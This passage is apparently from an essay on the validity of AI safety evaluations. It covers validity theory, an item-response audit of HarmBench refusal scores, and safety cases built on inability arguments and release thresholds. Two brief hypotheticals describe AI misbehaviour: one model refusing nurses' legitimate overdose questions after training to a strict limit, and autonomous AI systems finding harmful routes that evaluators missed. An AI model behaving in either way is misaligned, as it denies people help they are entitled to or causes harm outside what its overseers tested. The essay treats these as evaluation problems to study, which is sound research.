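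This seems reasonable for timers, which rest on well-established physics. An automated judge has no comparable support, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's finding that different scoring procedures disagree widely about identical responses is the kind of specific reason for doubt that Kane has in mind. So a developer can't treat its judge as background knowledge, although it could reasonably treat the software that stores the responses that way. It is harder to decide how much evidence the remaining assumptions need. Freiesleben and Zezulka partly answer this by proposing that the consequences of a mistake should help set the standard of evidence. By that principle, a claim about help with biological weapons needs far more support than a claim about rude language. Neither they nor Kane give a threshold for either claim.

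The objection I find most worrying is that hardly anyone completes a validity argument. In 1990 Kane quoted a 1961 complaint that testers universally praise validity but do little on its behalf. He said his approach might encourage more work by identifying what needs doing and making progress visible, but he did not promise that it would solve the problem. Shepard (2016) agrees that the approach helps to set priorities, and considers this a clear answer to people who find the modern concept of validity too broad to be practical. Even so, *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, which came after the 2014 *Standards*, cites several authors who doubt that the theory has moved effectively into practice.

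The TOEFL is evidence that an organisation can build a validity argument, but the work took more than a decade. Discussions about a new version of the test began in the early 1990s, two large field studies followed between 2002 and 2004, and ETS launched the test in 2005. Validation research continues today. A developer that replaces its model every few months can't work on that schedule. It could carry some evidence over to the next model, such as a study of which harmful requests people send, but it would have to repeat at least part of the check on the judge, because a new model may write in a style that the judge scores less accurately.

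## The causal view: the attribute must exist and produce the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They reject the idea, which Kane's approach allows, that a well-supported interpretation can count as valid even if the attribute it names turns out not to exist. On their definition, the invented 400-prompt test would be valid for "tendency to refuse harmful requests" if models really differ in that tendency and those differences cause differences in their scores. Validity in this sense does not depend on what the developer can prove or how it uses the scores.

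### Validity as a fact about the test

Borsboom thinks that Messick and Kane treated two questions as one, namely whether a test measures an attribute and how well anyone can show that it does. To separate them, Borsboom invents a test in which people write down any number from 70 to 130, and interprets the answers as measuring no psychological attribute. Studies that found no correlation between the answers and IQ or height would support this interpretation very well. The interpretation is therefore valid, although the test is useless. Considering only interpretations like "this test measures intelligence" would exclude this example, but Borsboom argues that calling an interpretation valid would then just mean that it is true.

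The causal definition also makes correlations less important. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales don't measure height. Similarly, a safety score could correlate strongly with other safety scores but measure something else that happens to vary with them, such as model size. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the processes through which an attribute affects the scores. For a refusal test, that means studying how a request leads a model to refuse and how that refusal produces the judge's score.

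The causal view implies that validity does not come in degrees. It also implies that a noisy test can be valid, contrary to the usual rule that a test must be reliable to be valid. Borsboom separates how precisely a test measures an attribute from whether it measures the attribute at all.

In *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, Borsboom and Markus (2013) used a historical case against Kane. Eighteenth-century chemists interpreted some of their measurements as amounts of phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off. Their evidence was strong by the standards of the time, so Kane's theory, taken at face value, implies that their interpretations were valid. But phlogiston doesn't exist, so nobody can measure an amount of it. Borsboom and Markus suggested ways Kane could amend the theory to answer this objection. Kane protested that talk of truth "seems hollow" in many testing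 situations, including most high-stakes ones.

Part of this dispute is about the word "validity". *Whose consensus is it anyway* (2012) attributes many of the problems in validity theory to the word's two meanings, one a factual claim about a test and the other a judgement about an interpretation. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, finds both definitions odd. "Validity" seems to add nothing to "measurement" if a valid test is one that measures its attribute, and if validity is the strength of an argument, testers could just talk about the argument's strength.

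The choice still matters in practice, because a developer who takes the causal view is more likely to notice that "harmlessness" might be a single name for several largely unrelated things. If it is, the developer should be able to tell from the pattern of passes and failures on individual prompts.

### Item response theory

Psychometricians look for such patterns with item response theory, a family of equations for predicting how each test taker will do on each question (or "item"). The data are a table with one row per AI model, one column per prompt, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for pass or fail. A model's average score is the mean of its row, so it doesn't depend on which prompts the model passed, only on how many.

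The theory gives each model an ability, θ. On a refusal test, θ stands for the tendency to refuse. Each item has a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and a prompt that disguises its harmful purpose would probably be a difficult one. Items also differ in discrimination, a, which is how sharply they separate models just above their difficulty from models just below it. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

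P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the probability of passing is 0.5. Suppose one model is a unit above an item's difficulty and another is a unit below it. If a is 2, they pass with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the item distinguishes them well. If a is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the item distinguishes them poorly. Statisticians observe only the passes and failures, and look for the values of θ, a and b that make the whole table of results as probable as possible.

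The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, assumes that all items discriminate equally. A three-parameter version adds a floor below which the probability of passing can't fall. In a multiple-choice exam with four options, guessing would put the floor at around 0.25. In a safety test, inability could create a floor, because a model that never memorised a song can't reproduce the lyrics, however willing it is.

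Truong and Koyejo (2025) explain in their textbook *AI Measurement Science* that if the Rasch model is correct, the number of items passed contains all the information about θ that the responses can give. If items differ in discrimination, the plain average discards some of that information. Reporting only a percentage therefore assumes a lot about the items, but this can be tested. For example, every item should correlate positively with the total score. They describe a study that searched nine benchmarks for items that violate such conditions. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, with faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording.

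### Checking for one attribute

The equation above gives each model a single θ. If one attribute drives all the responses, giving each model a second or third θ should not improve predictions much. Checking this is a test of dimensionality. A model that passes one group of prompts and fails another might have two separate tendencies, or the second group might just be harder, so the test needs the difficulty parameters to tell these explanations apart.

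Another check compares groups of models, such as those built by different developers. Models with the same θ should have the same chance of passing an item, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, the item shows differential item functioning, and something other than the intended attribute affects the response. A difference between the groups' average scores doesn't establish this, since one group may have more of the attribute.

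The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. Let A and B be the numbers of models in the first group that pass and fail the item, C and D the same for the second group, and N the total in the band. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

Suppose that in a single band, 6 of 8 models from one developer pass an item and 1 of 4 from another do. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for the first developer and 1 to 3 for the second, so the odds ratio is 9. A ratio near 1 for all bands combined would mean that models in the same band have similar odds of passing the item, whichever developer made them.

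### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tests models on five datasets and reports one average. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the leaderboard in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to find out whether a single tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts could produce the scores. They considered refusal a strong candidate for a real attribute because developers train models to refuse.

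Four of the datasets might measure refusal, but three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, were saturated. The 81 models in the audit had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on these three, which left too little variation to analyse. A saturated test can still be valid, just as a metre stick still measures length when all the rods are equally long. *Rethinking psychological measurement*, a later causal account, distinguishes the validity potential of a test from the realised validity of particular scores. In those terms, the three datasets may have the potential to measure refusal in weaker models but provide almost no information about differences between these 81.

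The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a mean pass rate of 0.67. The audit used 398 of its 400 prompts: 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 that embed a request in a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Two automated judges had scored each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score. For each of five random splits, they hid a fifth of the resulting table, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden cells.

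Their main measure was log-loss, which penalises a prediction for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows log-loss converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each statistical model gave to the true outcome.

| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters | 0.470 | 0.63 |
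| One dimension, one parameter | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| One dimension, three parameters | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 | 0.75 |
| Three named factors (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| Seven named factors (categories of harm) | 0.255 | 0.77 |

The 0.470 should be given little weight, because the fitting procedure probably failed to find the best values. The two-parameter version contains the one-parameter version as a special case, so it should fit the data at least as well, but the audit's fit statistics imply that it did worse even on the cells used to fit it. The fairer comparison is between 0.322, the best result for one dimension, and 0.258, the result for three factors. That difference is moderate but very consistent, with the three-factor version doing better on all five splits by between 0.060 and 0.067. The one-parameter versions showed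 a similar gap (0.330 against 0.263), so the finding doesn't depend on letting discriminations vary.

Stewart and colleagues prefer three factors to seven because three predict almost as well with fewer parameters. They don't claim to have found the true number. The standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785. The copyright factor correlates less strongly with both, at 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. This makes sense, since reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it.

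When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, two factors still beat one on every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Some of this small gap may come from the fitting, because the one-dimensional model in this comparison was the two-parameter kind that had fitted so badly on the full data. The audit is good evidence that copyright doesn't belong in the same score as the other prompts, but much weaker evidence that direct and contextual requests test different things.

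The comparison of developers gave a similar result. The 21 OpenAI models had a mean pass rate of 0.866, and the 11 Anthropic models had one of 0.889. When the audit matched models on overall refusal ability, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 items on which the two developers' models still differed, and a logistic regression method flagged 17. The thresholds for flagging came from 5,000 simulated datasets with no real group differences. When the audit instead matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright prompts, the totals fell to 1 and 2. Matching within the seven categories of harm left a few flags, mostly for cybercrime.

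So most of the apparent differences between developers could come from forcing unlike prompts into one ability score, but they could also be real. As Stewart and colleagues point out, a separate score for copyright prompts is estimated from those same prompts, and can absorb a real difference in how two companies' models handle copyright.

### Limits of the audit

Eighty-one models is a small sample for estimating the properties of 398 items, and the models are far from independent, because many share a developer and a training pipeline. Some entries are the same model in two settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. The audit also divides the models into three ability bands, which leaves fewer than four Anthropic models per band on average. The newest models date from late 2025, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

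The pass mark was so strict that a response one judge rated slightly below perfect counted the same as full instructions for a weapon. Another threshold might have produced a different structure, but Stewart and colleagues did not test one. They also did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method.

The judges are a more serious worry because their errors could create a dimension that has nothing to do with the models' behaviour. An error that affected all models equally on a given prompt would only change the prompt's apparent difficulty. But if the judges were lenient towards long answers full of caveats only on contextual prompts, models that write in that style would do unusually well on those prompts, and the analysis would find a "contextual" factor. The two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, are also among the 81 models tested. If GPT-4o favours the style of other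 OpenAI models on some prompts, it could produce differential item functioning between developers. The audit has no human scores that would rule this out.

Borsboom's definition of validity requires the attribute to be a cause of the differences in scores, but not the only cause. A general tendency to refuse could affect every HarmBench score even if memorisation also affected some of them. The audit therefore gives good reason to stop reading the HarmBench average as a pure measure of refusal, but it doesn't show that no such tendency exists.

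### What an average can hide

A composite score can hide important differences between models, which is a problem even for readers who don't care about latent attributes. Suppose two models each pass 318 of the 398 HarmBench prompts, or 80%. One fails 80 copyright prompts, and the other fails 80 prompts from other categories, including requests for help with cybercrime and chemical weapons. Few people would consider these models equally safe.

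Borsboom distinguishes measuring from indexing. Socioeconomic status, for example, is often a weighted sum of income, education and neighbourhood, and using it doesn't require believing that a hidden quantity called status causes all three. The sum is an index, and people choose its components by convention and usefulness. A composite safety score can be defensible on the same terms, but then someone has to defend the weights. A plain average over HarmBench gives copyright almost twice the weight of chemical and biological harm, because there are 100 copyright prompts and 56 chemical and biological ones. It is hard to see why a release decision should use those weights.

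### Which safety claims need an attribute

Some safety claims are about how often a model behaves a certain way across a defined set of requests. To estimate that rate, evaluators need correct scoring and a good sample of the requests. It doesn't matter whether one tendency or several produced the responses. Other claims assume that the responses have a common cause.

| Claim | Does it need a common attribute? | Evidence it needs |
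|---|---|---|
| The model refuses about 98% of requests of a defined kind | No | Correct scoring and a representative sample |
| Model A refuses more of these requests than model B | No | The same prompts and equally accurate scoring for both |
| Model A has a stronger general tendency to refuse than model B | Yes | One dimension that predicts well, and items that work alike for both developers |
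| The model will refuse kinds of harmful request that nobody tested | Yes, or another reason to expect the kinds to go together | Refusals in some categories predict refusals in categories held back |
| Training strengthened the model's general tendency to refuse | Yes | Experiments that change the tendency and observe the scores |

For most release decisions, separate rates for each kind of harm look more useful than an estimate of general refusal. A developer that wants to know whether its model helps with chemical weapons should test that directly rather than rely on a high θ. This favours the argument view, under which the developer can claim a rate without also claiming that an underlying attribute produces it.

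However, a claim that a model is "safe to release" almost always covers more than the developer's population of prompts. People who want to misuse the model will make other requests, including some that no evaluator thought of. To say anything about those requests, the developer needs a reason to expect behaviour on tested prompts to carry over, and a general tendency to refuse would be such a reason. The causal view is most useful for this kind of claim because it requires the developer to specify the proposed common cause of behaviour on tested and untested prompts.

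The developer in the invented example can't look for that cause in its 400 scores, because dimensionality tests depend on differences between models and it has tested only one. Even if scores from many models fit a single dimension, that wouldn't show a common cause within each model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that an attribute can explain differences between individuals without describing a process inside any one of them. One dimension could account for the differences among 81 models even if a given model refused cybercrime and harassment requests for unrelated reasons.

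### Evidence that could settle the matter for refusal

A better version of the HarmBench audit would use more models with less shared ancestry, keep the intermediate scores, and have people re-score a sample of responses from every type of prompt. It could also estimate each model's tendency from six categories of harm and predict its refusals in the seventh. If those predictions were no better than ones based on the category's average pass rate, a general tendency would be of little use for claims about untested requests.

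Good predictions would not prove that the tendency exists. Truong and Koyejo contrast item response theory with network models, in which skills influence each other directly and the "attribute" is only a summary of them. Both kinds of model can produce correlated item scores. The most direct causal test is to intervene. Truong and Koyejo note that increasing an ability while holding everything else constant should raise scores on a valid test of it, but that such clean interventions are rare.

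Developers are better placed to try this than psychologists, because they can make copies of a model and train each copy differently. They could train some copies to refuse requests about cybercrime and harassment, leave the others alone, and test all of them on chemical weapons. If a single tendency produces refusals across these categories, the trained copies should refuse more of the chemical weapons requests too. The test should include harmless requests, since training could also make a model refuse everything. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because the training might have created a common tendency that the original model lacked.

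Any factor that does emerge might be given the wrong name. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in work on capabilities. Factor models explain many benchmark scores by a few hidden abilities, but they don't account for scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with more parameters, data and computation. As a result, the main "ability" they extract is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws don't account for measurement error, so the capabilities they extract fit the observed benchmarks too closely and are hard to interpret.

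Kearns combines the two in a structured capabilities model, in which size influences a set of hidden capabilities and these influence benchmark scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models, the structured model did better than ordinary factor models on indices that reward a good fit with few parameters, and it removed the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law method.

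Kearns studied capabilities, so the results don't carry over directly to refusal, but the same mistake would be easy to make with safety scores. In the HarmBench data, models available only through their developers had a mean pass rate of 0.776, against 0.507 for models with openly available weights. A factor that separated these groups might reflect a general tendency to refuse, or it might reflect size, release date or how much each company spent on safety training. To tell these apart, researchers would have to add those variables to the statistical model and see whether a refusal factor was still needed.

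## The safety-case view: the decision to release is what needs justifying

Suppose the 2% in the invented example is exactly right: the judge made no mistakes, the 400 prompts were typical of harmful requests, and real users get unsafe responses at the same rate as the evaluators did. If users send the model one million harmful requests a month, it will give 20,000 unsafe responses a month. The developer still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and measuring the 2% more precisely would not help.

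The decision to release depends partly on what those responses contain and what people do with them. Many companies would release the model if all 20,000 were crude jokes, but most would not if a handful were working instructions for a nerve agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a standard engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The 2% is only the probability of an unsafe response, which may not lead to harm, and it does not measure severity.

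Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and oil industries handle this problem with a safety case. They start from the decision and work back to the evidence needed to justify it, so a test score matters only where the argument depends on it.

### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of a change in regulation, from requiring operators to comply with detailed rules to setting goals and requiring operators to show how they met them. The reasoning was that operators know their own systems best and that detailed rules lag behind fast-moving technology. Both points apply to AI, but the arrangement also means that a company writes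 the argument for its own product.

A British defence standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. The invented developer could write a very short one as follows.

| Part | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering this text-only chatbot to adults for six months, without tools or internet access, creates no more than a tolerable risk of harm |
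| Sub-claims | The model gives no usable help with weapons that could kill many people. Its other unsafe responses are rare and do little damage. Staff will notice serious misuse within a day and stop it |
| Evidence | Tests for each kind of harm, scored by experts; records from a limited trial; a drill in which staff had to find planted misuse |
| Assumptions | Users send no more than a million harmful requests a month, and nobody steals the model |
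| Remaining risk | Some users will obtain insulting or mildly dangerous text, and a named executive accepts this |

In September 2026 OpenAI published definitions of a safety claim and a safety case that closely match this structure. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports both definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. The developer should state which risks and conditions the claim applies to, what it assumes and where it stops holding. A safety case combines such claims into a single argument that the company adequately manages the risks of a given activity. It must also state its assumptions, the uncertainties and the remaining risk.

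"The model is safe to release" does not meet the definition of a safety claim, because it names no risk, condition or limit. The definition of a safety case is looser, because it depends heavily on who decides what "adequately" means. Safety engineers leave that decision to a risk owner, the person who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and the reasoning in between. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. The missing argument is what Toulmin calls a warrant, the reasoning that links data to a claim.

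### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues' BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") template links arguments at several levels. The ethical argument at the top concerns who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it is an argument about the whole system, including the people who operate and monitor it. The lowest level is about the AI model itself, with one version for models built for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models like the one behind a chatbot.

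One claim in the ethical argument is that no group bears risk without benefiting. This could be hard to establish for a chatbot, because a poisoner who used it might harm people who had never used it. Even an accurate refusal rate has no bearing on this claim.

The template is easier to follow when the purpose is clear. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a satellite carries a neural network that looks for wildfires and alerts a ground station. The engineers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a real fire, or they might respond to a false alarm while a real fire burns elsewhere. For missed fires, they required the service to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. For false alarms, they set a limit of 52 a month, the average for an existing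 alert service.

A single accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between these hazards. Using an existing service as the baseline also means the engineers don't have to decide in the abstract how many false alarms are tolerable, although it assumes that people were right to tolerate the old rate. The 95% has no such baseline. Habli and colleagues leave its justification to a separate "confidence argument", which a sceptical reader should probably check first.

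In another example, researchers changed a system's design because of a hazard. The AI system recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, and sudden large changes in the dose of one type of drug can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The researchers found that the system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. They retrained the system with a penalty for large changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the comparison alone doesn't establish that 8% is safe enough for a hospital.

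General-purpose models fit the template less well because safety depends on context, which a developer often doesn't know in advance. Habli and colleagues suggest dealing with the most dangerous capabilities first, whatever the context, and assessing other risks once the use is known. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome with it or that controls reduce the risk enough.

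### Arguing that the model cannot do it

An argument of the first kind is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list it alongside arguments from control, the model's trustworthiness and deference to credible AI advisers. It's attractive because it requires no trust in the model's intentions or in the safeguards around it. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, used it to sketch an early safety case, which breaks the claim into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system has not crossed them. They don't claim that such a case would be sound.

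Evaluators give a model proxy tasks because they can't let it attack a real hospital to test whether it could. For cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with risk models, deriving proxy tasks from them, defining the settings in which to test the model, and connecting these with the results. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the attacks.

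This conclusion depends on an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify: success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If D means that the model can do the dangerous task and P that it can do the proxy, the argument needs:

D → P, and therefore not-P → not-D

The assumption is false if the harm can occur by a route that avoids the proxy. Suppose the evaluators test whether a model can find a new flaw in a hospital's software, and it can't. An attacker could still use the model to write an email that persuades a nurse to reveal a password.

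A proxy task for an inability argument can therefore be easier than the real task, provided that every route to the harm requires the proxy task. Failure at an easier task is also more convincing evidence of inability. But many harmless models will pass an easy proxy and cause false alarms.

In practice a proxy is rarely strictly necessary, so the result changes the probability of danger without reducing it to zero. Suppose that before the test the evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and that a harmless model would fail the proxy 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail it only 10% of the time, then the chance that a model which failed is dangerous is:

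(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If a dangerous model would fail half the time because it often has another route, the answer is about 12%. Repeating the same proxy task wouldn't help much, since the model would still have its other route.

Barnett and Thiergart also assume that the evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm and have elicited the model's full abilities. They think evaluators who understand the threats as well as the attackers do might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse. They don't see how to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might find methods that no person would consider. Clymer and colleagues add that the model's inability to cause harm has to last as long as the model is in use. Users will build other software around it, and the developer's testers are unlikely to have found the best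 version of that software for any given task.

The hypothetical developer can't use its 2% failure rate for an inability argument. A refusal test measures what a model does when asked, and a model that refuses 98% of requests about nerve agents may still know how to make one. The 8 unsafe responses are some evidence of ability. The developer has to argue from the model's behaviour and safeguards instead, so it needs to know what failure rate it can tolerate.

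### From a rate to a decision

A simple way to connect the rate with harm is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm per month = N × p × c × s

N is the number of harmful requests, or exposure, and p is the rate of unsafe responses. c is the chance that an unsafe response leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, and s is the severity of that harm. With a million harmful requests a month, a p of 2% and a c of 1 in 10,000, the developer should expect two harmful events each month. The value of c here is invented, and c is probably the hardest of the four to estimate.

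The developer can also start from the number of events it would tolerate, T, and work out the highest acceptable rate:

maximum p = T / (N × c)

If the developer would tolerate one event every two months (T = 0.5), the limit is 0.5%, and the model fails. With 100,000 requests a month instead of a million, the limit is 5%, and the same model passes. T depends on the severity of the harm, because a developer might tolerate a few fraudulent emails but no poisonings. The developer should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm, and its overall 2% isn't the right figure to compare with any of these limits.

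Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think a principle from British safety regulation eases the problem. Under it, a risk owner must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite improvement, so someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate limit on its probability.

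The decision also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. The developer could wrongly pass a dangerous model, or wrongly fail an acceptable one and deprive people of something useful. If q is the probability that the model is unacceptably dangerous, given all the evidence, then releasing it has the lower expected cost when:

q < cost of wrongly failing / (cost of wrongly passing + cost of wrongly failing)

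If wrongly passing a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly failing it, the developer should release the model only when q is below 1%. The better of the two proxy tasks above left a 2.6% chance of danger, so that result would not be enough to justify release. If the ratio were 20 to 1, the limit would be 4.8% and the same result would be enough. Two companies could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the release, and readers can't tell why unless each company states its ratio.

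### How testing bodies set a pass mark

Examination boards face a similar problem when they choose a cut score, or pass mark. In the widely used Angoff method, a board assembles a panel of experts, such as experienced nurses for a nursing exam. Each expert imagines a candidate who is only just fit to practise and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. If they total 68 on a 100-question exam, the provisional pass mark is 68. Panels often revise their estimates after seeing real results. A governing body then makes the final choice, and may raise or lower the mark depending on whether it considers it worse to pass an unfit candidate or to fail a fit one.

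In the contrasting-groups method, experts who know the candidates' work sort the candidates into two groups, competent and not yet competent. The board then sets the pass mark at the score that best separates the two groups.

The statistician Gene Glass argued in 1978 that all such pass marks are arbitrary. Defenders replied that they depend on judgment but needn't be capricious, which seems right as long as the judges are qualified and explain their reasoning. An AI developer could borrow the Angoff method by asking experts how often the worst model they would accept could comply with each harmful request. They might say never for nerve agents and one time in twenty for insults. The contrasting-groups method would be much harder to use, because it requires models already known to have caused acceptable or unacceptable amounts of harm, and there are few good records of that.

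Developers should choose the limit before they see the results. The hypothetical developer could commit in writing not to release the model if experts find usable weapons instructions in any of the 400 responses, or if more than 0.5% of responses to requests about fraud are unsafe. Either result would refute the claim, and the developer could not easily explain it away.

Company policies rarely seem this definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. According to the review, low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the field's youth can't be the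 whole explanation, since at least one company already follows each of the better practices.

### The consequences of using the threshold

Messick thought testers should examine the effects of using a test, including unintended ones, but he didn't think every bad effect makes a test invalid. Failing may have serious consequences for candidates who lack the skill without revealing a fault in the test. The harm is evidence against the interpretation of their scores if candidates fail because the test omits part of the skill or demands something irrelevant.

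Suppose the invented developer trains its next model to meet a strict limit on unsafe responses, and the model starts refusing nurses who ask which overdoses are dangerous. By Messick's reasoning, this consequence counts against the test because it results from construct under-representation. The 400 prompts contain no innocent requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The wildfire engineers avoided the same mistake by limiting false alarms as well as missed fires. The developer could likewise limit refusals of innocent requests.

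Borsboom's definition of validity leaves out consequences, and testing specialists still disagree about whether validity should include them. A developer writing a safety case can ignore that dispute because it is trying to justify a decision, and the decision's effects matter whether or not they count as part of validity.

### When the evidence is an expectation

Some decisions rest on more than test scores. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in AI research, which applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

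No evaluation of current models could have established this by itself, so checking it requires Anthropic's forecast and the reasons for it. Barnett and Thiergart list several assumptions behind such forecasts, including that evaluators track everything that increases capability and that their forecasts are accurate. They noted in 2024 that forecasters had no track record to justify confidence in their accuracy.

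Weak evidence is easier to accept here because Anthropic used an expectation to conclude that a threshold for caution applied. If the expectation is wrong, the company may take precautions it didn't need, or take them too early. Using an expectation to conclude that the next model will be harmless would be far more dangerous. By the inequality above, a decision needs less evidence when a mistake would do less harm.

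OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for evidence other than evaluations when assessing risk, including outside research, market analyses, expert consultation and monitoring after release. A safety case can include all of these, but its authors have to explain how each one supports the claim. Otherwise, a favourable market analysis could offset a bad test result.

### What measurement theory gives a safety case, and what it gets back

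Feakins and colleagues explain that the evidence at the bottom of a safety-case diagram should refer to data or results and should not be a claim. "The judge marked 8 of 400 responses unsafe" meets this requirement, but "The model gives unsafe responses 2% of the time" is a claim because it already depends on the scoring and generalization inferences. Measurement theory gives the engineer ways to test both inferences, and a reason to ask whether "harmfulness" is one attribute or several before building a branch of the case on it.

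Safety engineering supplies much of what Kane's decision inference leaves open. Safety engineers list the hazards, state who accepts the remaining risk, and keep revising the safety case until the system goes out of service. They also use evidence about how the system was built. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They criticise most work on AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at the time of release.

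That criticism is fair, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers train a frontier model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than understanding and implementing each of its abilities. A record of careful training decisions is useful, but it can't support as much of the argument as a record of an aircraft's design, so tests have to support more. The quality of the measurements therefore probably matters more in a safety case for AI than in one for an aircraft.

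### Confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that careful work on it would have exposed the danger. The people responsible had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

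Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this kind of failure because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She prefers analyses that start by looking for ways the system could be unsafe. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics, Leveson among them, have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that industries adopt them on "face validity". This admission is quite damaging, because testing specialists use that term for a test that merely looks as if it measures the right thing.

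The usual reply is to make someone argue the other side, which has some experimental support. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on capital punishment a mixed set of studies to evaluate. Asking them to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result worked much better.

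OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models include a similar exercise. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different member of staff must look for holes in the safety case, independently assess the risk, and write a dissent report. The training team must respond before senior leaders review the case, and any one of those leaders can veto the training run. The company must also have a plan for pausing training at once if something new, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be difficult.

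These rules address Leveson's objection fairly directly, but they cover training runs, not releases, and the person who writes the dissent works for the company that wants to train the model. That is a reason to add outside challengers. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications for third-party experts to review, and OpenAI has published principles for outside assessors. A separate "risk case" against the system may not be the best way to organise the challenge. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing one alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

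Anyone assigned to challenge the hypothetical developer's safety case would easily find a first objection, because every figure in it so far comes from one automated judge whose scores nobody has checked.

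## Whether the raters score responses correctly

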